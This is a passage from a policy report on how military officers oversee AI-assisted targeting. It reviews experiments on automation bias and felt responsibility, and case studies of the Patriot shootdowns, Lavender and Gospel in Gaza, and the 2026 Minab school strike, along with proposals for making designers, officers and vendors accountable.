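Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so these percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the predicted chance of following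 wrong advice was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. This gives some support to the view that commanders can use test records sensibly.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. It counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice, and the number of trials is about the same as the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

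The cadets did better than the public, but the experiment cannot show that accountability was the reason. The cadets had more training, knew more about AI, and took the test in 2025 rather than 2022. They may also have felt more responsible because they expect to make such decisions for real. However, the researchers did not vary accountability, and the cadets faced no consequences for wrong answers.

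### When the machine seems to share the blame

If feeling accountable makes people check more, AI advice could make them less careful by weakening that feeling. Cummings argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. The operator is physically far from the target and sees it only as a symbol on a screen. The operator may also begin to treat the computer as an authority, or as an agent that made the decision, and so feel less responsible for the consequences.

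Cummings draws partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a "learner", who was really an actor. When people could see the learner, 70 per cent refused to continue, but only 35 per cent refused when the learner was in another place and out of contact. These experiments concern distance from a victim, not advice from a computer. On computers, Cummings cites interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that even people with technical training hold computers partly responsible for errors.

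Small design choices may weaken people's sense of responsibility. Cummings describes a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, and objects that the dog made planning a lethal attack feel like a game. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people in groups tend to leave the effort to others. This could help, but it would also remove reviewers who might catch a mistake.

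An experiment by the Royal Military Academy in Brussels comes closer to testing the argument on soldiers. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack. According to the preprint, they had to consider whether enemies were present and how likely an attack was to cause collateral damage. They worked with two AIs that behaved differently, and the AIs' behaviour influenced their decisions.

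The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. The researchers also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event. Researchers usually do this by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which seems shorter to people who feel they caused the effect. The indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult trials, so the cadets did not simply disengage when a decision was hard.

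Together with the pilot study, this result suggests a problem for the incentive claim. The pilots who felt accountable were the ones who checked, and the cadets felt less responsible once an AI was advising them. A military could therefore leave an officer's formal accountability unchanged and still get less checking. This remains a plausible guess, because neither study measured both whether AI advice lowers felt responsibility and whether that reduces checking.

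Civilian experiments suggest that some people want distance from their decisions. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes people who divided money with someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. People who were generally more generous were also more likely to involve it, perhaps because they find it harder to be selfish openly. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat* reports on 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, in which participants cheated more when they could delegate the task to an AI. They cheated most readily when they only had to name a goal instead of giving explicit instructions.

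The comparison with the cheating experiments is loose, because officers do not make money by approving a target. But an officer under pressure to keep up also benefits from not having to think of each approval as a personal decision. Nils Köbis, one of the researchers on those experiments, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that interfaces should make it harder for people to shift responsibility to the machine.

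The wording on the screen may also matter. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor on an AI that had caused harm. People assigned responsibility differently when they read that "Dr. AI" had given advice than when they read that someone had used an AI system to give it. The wording had less effect on people who were used to such systems. A targeting screen could therefore avoid presenting a score as a colleague's opinion.

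### Explanations that people trust and explanations that they use

A military most needs explanations that raise trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong, but much of the research tests whether explanations increase trust overall. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). The analysis does not establish whether the additional trust was deserved.

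Explanations can raise trust in a poor system. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had people judge loan applications with help from one AI that was about 90 per cent accurate and another about 65 per cent accurate. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 when users could question the system. Participants also accepted the worse AI more readily if they could follow or challenge its reasoning. The study had only 15 participants in four groups, so its results are an illustration rather than firm evidence.

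Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they give the user something specific to check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In Chan's lending experiment, participants overrode the AI more often after an explanation revealed a fault they could recognise. "Phone sighting, five weeks old" similarly gives a lieutenant something specific to check, while a fluent paragraph about suspicious activity might only be reassuring.

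Sometimes the missing information is a single number. Wood blamed the USS Vincennes disaster partly on a poor interface, and Cummings specifies that the display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to work this out during the fight by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. They believed the Iranian airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Kahn and colleagues describe the disaster as a case of people rejecting a correct answer from a machine, since the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft as civilian. A clear display of the climb rate would have supported the system's answer.

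People find advice harder to resist when they have no fact to check it against. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control exercise. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After they answered, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians to save soldiers. Thirty cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer, and the robot was as persuasive as the human.

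The adviser then recommended the opposite, which would protect civilians but lose more soldiers, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. No group answered the question twice without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. The result is still worrying for software that advises whether an attack is proportionate. Cadets wrote down their reasons after each piece of advice, but this did not make their answers stable.

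### Two minutes for each recommendation

Even a careful officer with a good explanation has limited attention. A lieutenant who receives 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift would have two minutes for each, even without taking a break. That is far more than the few seconds described in disputed press reports from Gaza, but too short to request and study new imagery.

The lieutenant could instead glance at every recommendation and use the remaining time to check some of them properly. Suppose a glance at a score takes 30 seconds, reading an explanation as well takes a minute, and a proper check takes ten minutes. If the software is right 94 per cent of the time, about 18 of the 300 recommendations are wrong.

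| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on first looks | 150 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Time left for proper checks | 450 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Recommendations properly checked | 45 | 30 |
| Errors found if chosen at random | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Reading the explanations leaves the lieutenant time for 30 proper checks instead of 45, so explanations that do not help the lieutenant choose what to check make things worse. Without explanations, 45 checks would find 2.7 errors on average. For 30 checks to find as many, at least 9 per cent of the checked recommendations must be wrong, compared with 6 per cent of all recommendations. If the explanations are good enough that 30 per cent of the checked recommendations are wrong, the lieutenant finds nine of the 18 errors and misses the rest.

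Accountability does not give the lieutenant more time in a shift. It might lead the lieutenant to choose more carefully what to check, or to refuse to keep pace, which requires superiors to accept a backlog. Otherwise the lieutenant is accountable for 300 decisions after properly examining only 30 or 45.

Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that an approval button does not prove that a human is in control. Oliverio (2026) reported the hearing for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and the ethicist Joe Chapa among the other witnesses. Both addressed human review and later audits.

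The arithmetic supports Mysyshyn. A record of 300 approvals looks the same whether the lieutenant checked 45 recommendations or none. An auditor would learn more by comparing the approval rate with the software's accuracy. If the software is right 94 per cent of the time, 18 of the 300 recommendations are wrong, so a lieutenant who approves 297 must have approved at least 15 wrong ones. The auditor doesn't need to know which recommendations were wrong, as long as someone has measured the software's accuracy under similar conditions.

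### Conditions that no study has tested

The experiments cover separate parts of the problem, and the combination that matters most for the incentive claim is missing. No published study has tested any of these conditions:

- serving officers who review AI-nominated targets while facing a real risk to their careers or liberty;
- the same officers with and without explanations, and with and without accountability, so that the effect of each is visible;
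- process accountability against outcome accountability when an AI recommends the target;
- a full shift with hundreds of recommendations, in which most errors never come to light.

A military could test the second condition by giving four groups of officers the same nominations, some deliberately wrong. Two groups would see only scores, and two would also see the evidence behind them. In each pair, one group would know that a board of senior officers would question them about their decisions and record the result in their files. The organisers would count how many false targets each group rejected and how often officers opened the evidence.

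If the incentive claim is right, officers facing the board should open the evidence more often and catch more of the false targets. If they avoid the evidence, as Chan's loan officers avoided explanations that might have cost them a bonus, then personal accountability reduces the use of explanations. The exercise should also count the genuine targets that each group rejects, because frightened officers could reject every false target by approving nothing.

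## Who answered and what was redesigned after real errors

Real errors provide some of the evidence missing from the experiments, because serving officers made the decisions and people died. But armed forces keep most of the records secret, and nobody can repeat a strike to test whether a better display would have changed the outcome. Four questions help compare these cases: what the system showed its operators, what they could have known, whom the military held to account, and what anyone changed in the system afterwards. The answers are fairly complete for the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. They are in dispute for Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza, and still emerging for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

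### The Patriot shootdowns

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, on their screen. They queried its transponder and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. They hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both airmen.

War on the Rocks says the battery was in automatic mode, but the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, said the crew chose to fire. The automated part of the error was the classification. Patriot's software classified objects by how they flew, and the board found its criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad. Programmers had based them on missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq might have had.

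The crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the identification modes, and the Tornado's own transponder had probably failed. The board considered the crew fully trained to recognise threats, but not false alarms. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later wrote that testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war, and that neither software updates nor training had properly fixed the problem.

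On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). Crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and the computer fired without a further order.

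Commanders changed the procedures within days, first with the standby rule and then with the order to switch to manual mode. Changing the design took much longer. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also noted that the transponder system had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army revised Patriot's software in later upgrades, but Hawley argued in 2011 that the Army was still relying too much on equipment and too little on preparing crews.

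Even rare misclassifications mattered because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The board reported about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks in the period it examined. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms, nearly a third of the total. A crew that knew this would treat a lone missile symbol with more suspicion than a crew that had learned to trust the screen.

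An explainable model would probably not have saved either aircraft. Patriot's classification rules were already simple enough for an engineer to read. A line such as "classified by speed and descent; no transponder reply" might have made the crew that shot down the Tornado hesitate, but they had a minute and believed a missile was aimed at them. Knowing beforehand how often the rules were wrong would have helped more. Near Karbala, nobody was considering the software's reasons when the missile launched. The officer needed a clear warning that "ready" would fire it.

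The published findings don't name anyone the military punished, so there is no sign that personal blame led to the changes. The pressure for change came from American and allied deaths, and from institutions with the authority to investigate them. Britain could convene its own board and publish its findings, but civilians on the other side of a war seldom have a government that can inspect the weapon.

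### Lavender and Gospel

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the main check was that the target was a man.

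By this account the army did not require officers to examine why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. It had approved Lavender for wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. The officers knew roughly which people the software sometimes marked by mistake: police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a phone that once belonged to a militant.

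If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Looking at every name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours of work. Ten minutes for each would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 people working eight-hour shifts could complete in a month. Not every name led to a strike, so the actual work would have been less. If the officers' account is right, the army set the 20-second pace by deciding how many people to assign and how fast it wanted targets.

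Gospel recommends buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machinery had produced 100 in a day. In November 2023, the army said it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. Such a match is a sound safeguard only if the person works from separate evidence.

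The army rejected Abraham's account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this denial is hard to accept, because in a recorded 2023 lecture reported by the Guardian, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that looks for new members of an armed group by their resemblance to known ones. The officer also stressed that people make the decisions. The lecture confirms that such a tool existed, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked its results after October 2023.

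Reporters have since corroborated one related claim from Abraham's sources, that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. There is no comparable document for the 20-second reviews, and the army has published neither an error rate for Lavender nor a log that would settle the matter.

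There is no public record of the army disciplining anyone over a target that Lavender or Gospel nominated. But it can act quickly when it chooses to. In April 2024 it dismissed two officers and reprimanded others within days of drone strikes that killed seven workers from World Central Kitchen, a food charity. Nobody has linked those strikes to Lavender. The army found that the strikes had broken its rules, and several of the dead were foreigners whose governments demanded answers. An officer who took 20 seconds to approve a wrongly marked man, under orders that required no further checks, would not have broken any rules.

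An explanation could have exposed some of the errors the officers described. If the screen had shown that a man's score depended on a phone, an analyst could have asked who was using the phone now. But the analyst would also have needed time to ask and a superior who wanted the answer. If the officers are right that nobody had to look at the reasons for a score, displaying them would have changed little.

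There is also no public evidence of a redesign, which is unsurprising when the army denies that the system works as its critics say. Public exposure did affect a supplier. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Reporters had said that officers used the calls to prepare air strikes. Microsoft's withdrawal did not make any targeting screen clearer.

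### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during morning lessons. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks had struck the building and its grounds.

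Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media. But Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), relaying Iran's Press TV, reports 168 dead in total, including 123 children. The highest count may come from someone mistaking that total for the number of children.

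Little of the information about the cause is official. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times printed in September 2026, relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who asked not to be named. CNN's account of what commanders approved also relies on anonymous sources.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Walls and a separate entrance divided the school from the base years before the strike | Anyone can check commercial satellite images |
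| American missiles hit the school | UN investigators, weapons experts who examined fragments, and unnamed US officials; the government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Commanders approved target records despite warnings that they were old | Unnamed sources, to CNN |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg |
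| There is no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault | A Palantir spokesperson |
| Palantir added new checks to Maven | One unnamed person |

### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show one compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and by 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american* reports that CNN found an image from December 2025 with dozens of people apparently playing in the yard. The American database used for targeting still listed the site as a Guard facility.

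One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026) complained that the school had still continued to pass revalidation as a military target, and asked what procedure analysts have for raising such a concern. Even repeated revalidation can miss changes at a site if each reviewer checks the existing record instead of the site itself.

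NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because a commercial image from a year earlier shows the playground clearly. The officials may have had a poorer picture or misread the one they had, and only the unpublished inquiry could show which.

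Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued in March that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and noted that Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Its sources blamed analysts rather than AI for missing public information or failing to enter it in the database. This is compatible with what officials later told Bloomberg, since people let the record go out of date and others then relied on software to catch the problem.

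### The warnings and the missing warning

The most damaging report is that senior commanders approved some targets despite alerts to verify old information again. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relates that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform carried these alerts, and a target with one could join the list only if a senior officer approved it. Two of the sources said commanders approved such targets for "expediency". By the sources' account, this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

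If the account is right, the military had already built much of what advocates of accountable design ask for. Before the attack, the system displayed a relevant weakness in plain language and required an identifiable senior person to accept the risk. Recording that person's name did not lead to a second look. It is not publicly known whether an officer considered the school's entry individually or cleared many entries together.

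The officials Bloomberg cited described almost the opposite problem. For reasons that are unclear, some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected the AI in Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The accounts can both be true, because different people may have looked at different screens. Commanders could have dismissed an alert in the target-development platform, and someone who later saw the approved target in Maven without an alert could have taken its absence as a good sign. This is a guess, but if it is right, engineers could fix the fault by keeping a warning attached to the target until someone resolves it.

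### More than a thousand targets in a day

US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that planners had to assess that many sites within days because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

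Analysts could not refresh every record in time, so they began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites came last, and some of their records were more than ten years old. This order makes sense for protecting troops but is a poor way to protect civilians, because a building's occupants can change in ten years.

A basic check could have been quick. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to look at a recent image of a site and search for its name and surroundings. For 1,000 sites, that is about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Some sites would need much more work, and a search would miss a school that had left no public trace, but the Minab school had left several.

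The law requires "feasible" verification, and lack of time is a weak excuse at the start of a war. Laurie Blank, a lawyer who served in the Pentagon under President Biden, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country launches the operation by choice. A government that sets the date of a first strike can take another day to verify its targets, unlike an air-defence crew with a missile symbol on its screen.

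### Many reviewers and one piece of evidence

People reviewed the target repeatedly, and confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. There is no evidence that an AI system chose the school by itself.

Several reviews are much safer than one only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. If five reviewers work from separate evidence and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a wrong target, about 3 per cent of wrong targets get past all five (0.5⁵). If all five read the same outdated record and can catch the error only by doubting the record, the chance of missing it may stay close to 50 per cent. Later reviewers may even feel more confident because earlier ones approved the target.

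After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They drew on a different source of information, mapping where civilians lived and worked near possible targets. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. About 200 people had once worked on it. Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth had cut several teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and officials would not say that one would certainly have caught the mistake.

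The Pentagon's inspector general also reviewed the department's civilian-harm work in May 2026. An inspector general can examine whether the department maintains its safeguards, which is a different task from establishing which officer accepted the school as a target and what was on the screen at the time.

### Would an explanation have saved the school?

The error was in the record, so even a perfect explanation of Maven's recommendation would not have corrected it. The screen might have read, "Listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. High priority for the first day." That would have described the software's reasoning accurately and made the site look like a better target.

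Information about the evidence would have been more likely to help. The note "last verified more than ten years ago; analyst reported changes in 2019" would have given a reviewer a reason to open a new image. Engineers would have had to connect two databases to display it, a dull task that a project leader could easily postpone.

Even this might have failed. If CNN's sources are right, commanders set aside an alert about old data. The alert apparently applied to many records, so they may have learned little from it about the school in particular. People soon stop noticing a warning that appears on hundreds of targets, but a note that someone has built a wall and a playground is much harder to dismiss. The best remedy was probably a specific warning, combined with enough analysts to resolve it and a rule that kept the target off the list until they had.

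### Palantir's denial and its new checks

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand tools like Maven differently from how the contract describes them.

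The denial is fair in that a company that neither classified the site nor agreed to check the classification is unlikely to deserve most of the blame. But designers should care what users believe a tool does. If staff thought Maven would catch old data and it would not, the screen needed to show that, whoever owned the database. Palantir also has former senior officers working at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They were close enough to hear of any such misunderstanding, but nothing published shows whether they did.

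After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence. According to one person familiar with the work, these functions look for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and have already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many wrong targets they find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms.

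These functions are more like a second inspection than an explanation. They may well do more good than a panel of reasons, because they look for evidence against the target, which a chain of confident reviewers tends not to do. The danger is that staff who mistakenly believed that Maven would detect stale records are now partly right, and may look less carefully at a target that passes. Whether this matters depends on which records the new checks miss.

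The reasons for the redesign are uncertain. It followed the strike and intense publicity. The military had publicly punished nobody, so a sanction on an officer cannot have been the cause, though fear of one might have led officers to ask for the checks. Palantir may also have wanted to protect its reputation and a large contract, or simply to stop the error from happening again. Its legal risk was probably a lesser concern, because American courts have given weapons suppliers considerable protection from liability over combat. Publicity is the more likely explanation, but this is not established because only a single anonymous source has described the change.

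### The inquiry

In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The findings reached Central Command in April. They were still there in July, according to Cohen (2026) in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

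Cohen's sources described two further problems. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, ending with a full review of the intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Analysts finished the first two within a week and could tell that the United States was responsible, but nobody ordered the third. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike, even though commanders still launching attacks on Iran could have learned from them. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

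That is a reasonable argument for taking time over a final report, but not for making other commanders wait for the practical lessons. An army can warn its units within a week that old records of fixed sites are unsafe, without first deciding whom to punish.

In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December, the Pentagon had neither published the report nor announced discipline for anyone. Officers may have received private reprimands, but the public and most officers who might learn from the example would not know.

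The UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* notes that the mission found the school had been "the intended point of impact". The mission also concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report covered a second American strike on the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. The report does not bind any court, but the Hindustan Times notes that it could help support a later case. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. That may describe the wider compound, but having missiles nearby does not make a school a military objective.

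For an individual officer, the reported alerts may matter more than anything about AI. An officer who saw a warning that the record was years out of date and approved the target to save time could be accused of recklessness. A prosecutor would still have to show that the officer knew of a serious risk to civilians at this site, and a general alert about old data may not prove that.

### Pressure from outside the chain of command

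The military has published no result, so members of Congress have tried to hold someone accountable. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 12 March to ask what part Maven had played, and the Pentagon declined to respond publicly because of the investigation. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Kaine asked for answers by 14 August, including who still had to sign off the report. The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. Because the 30 days start only at completion, the Pentagon could delay the deadline indefinitely by describing an almost finished inquiry as ongoing.

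In November, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, proposed articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cited the dismantling of the civilian-harm system and the deaths in Minab, among many other complaints. The House voted 211 to 204 to send them to committee, as Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House* reports. Hegseth called the charges policy disagreements. Democrats may revive the effort when they take control in January. Also in November, according to Sputnik, Iran's vice president for legal affairs said Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

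All this pressure targets the political leadership, the institution or the state. Hegseth decided how many people would work on civilian harm, a decision no lieutenant could have changed. But an impeachment vote is unlikely to establish why an analyst's note from 2019 never reached the targeting database. None of these efforts would by itself require a clearer on-screen display.

The Kabul strike is the nearest precedent for what public exposure can achieve. The military disciplined nobody, but the publicity helped produce a 2022 strategy, with staff and procedures meant to prevent similar errors. Current and former officials told Allam that those policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. The administration ended them within three years. By July 2026, after the deaths in Minab, Central Command had refilled a few of the staff posts.

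## Placing responsibility on people other than the operator

Before the Minab strike, no operator could have connected the two American databases, kept the civilian-harm teams fully staffed or added a check for stale records to Maven, but other people could have. Lawyers, engineers and defence ministries have proposed holding such people accountable alongside the operator or in the operator's place. They disagree about who should be accountable, and some of the people they choose could do far more than others to make a system explainable.

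| Who would answer | For what | To whom | Power to make the system more explainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers, testers and buyers | Goals, test standards and purchases | Their employers; in one proposal, criminal courts | High, until the purchase |
| A named senior officer in each organisation | Having the right checks and following them | The defence ministry | Indirect |
| The vendor | Promises in the contract | The buyer | High, if the contract asks for it |
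| The state | Harm to civilians | Victims or their government | High, but other ways of reducing harm would serve it as well |
| Anyone who contributed to an unlawful strike | That contribution | Criminal courts | From none to high |
| The commander | The decision to use the system, and its limits | Superiors and military courts | Can refuse or restrict the system |

### Before the software reaches a unit

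Much of what the lieutenant sees in the bus garage case depends on choices that other people made years earlier. Someone decided that the software should show a score instead of a file of evidence, and someone else accepted a test in which few of the buildings were workshops. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) argues that many of the most important decisions for accountability come before engineers write any code, when an organisation sets its goals, the risks it will accept and the division of work between people and machines. Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode had also addressed these early stages in 2025. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) similarly define responsible AI as AI whose actions are traceable and accountable throughout the system's life, and stress that people make the decisions in question.

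The engineers who build an AI system have the most power over its explanations because early changes take little work. An engineer who knows from the start that the screen must show the date of every record can store the date with the record. Adding dates later may mean rebuilding a dozen data feeds.

An official who approves a requirement this year may have changed jobs twice by the time a strike goes wrong. Unless the official signed a record of the choice and the reasons for it, an investigator will find only that "the programme" approved the requirement.

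Holland Michel raises a different objection, that blaming builders and testers for an error nobody knew about is no fairer than blaming the operator. This is right about errors that a careful search would have missed, but it doesn't excuse a tester who never looked. If the buyer knew the unit was going to an industrial city but accepted test results from open country, an inquiry can fairly ask why, even though nobody had yet heard of the garage.

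### Britain's named officers

In response to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers submit annual statements on how their organisations apply the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, which include "understanding", and support them with evidence that auditors can check.

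The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives the officers a narrower job than their title suggests. It says they are not responsible for building, testing, certifying or deploying AI systems, and calls their role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". If a British targeting tool gave a bus garage a score of 91, the senior officer would be accountable for whether the organisation had a process for catching unexplained scores, while somebody else would be accountable for that particular score.

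The post seems to have had a different name at first. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), organisations were then nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer". The title no longer includes "accountable", but the guidance still makes the officers accountable for carrying out ethics and compliance activities, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. An officer could meet that standard by completing the paperwork, even if the system's screen is confusing.

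JSP 936 gives a determined officer some grounds to ask for a more explainable system. Compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is, so the same targeting tool could pass with a screen that shows its evidence and fail with one that shows only a number. However, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the directive as an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools are still in development. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

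The ministry acknowledges that its senior officers do not control everything in their organisations that affects AI. They can set up checks, arrange training and report problems to their superiors, but they depend on the people who run the programme and on the vendor for a clearer display.

### What a warranty could do

A warranty is a vendor's promise that a product will have certain qualities, with a remedy for the buyer if it doesn't. The vendor answers to the military that bought the software, so the immunity that often protects contractors from injured people's lawsuits does not block a warranty claim.

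A vendor might promise that "for each nomination, the screen will show the source and date of any record whose removal would lower the score by ten points or more." A tester can check this by removing records one at a time. Such a screen would have shown the lieutenant the five-week-old phone sighting. A promise that the software will be "explainable" would be nearly useless, because the parties could argue for years about what it meant.

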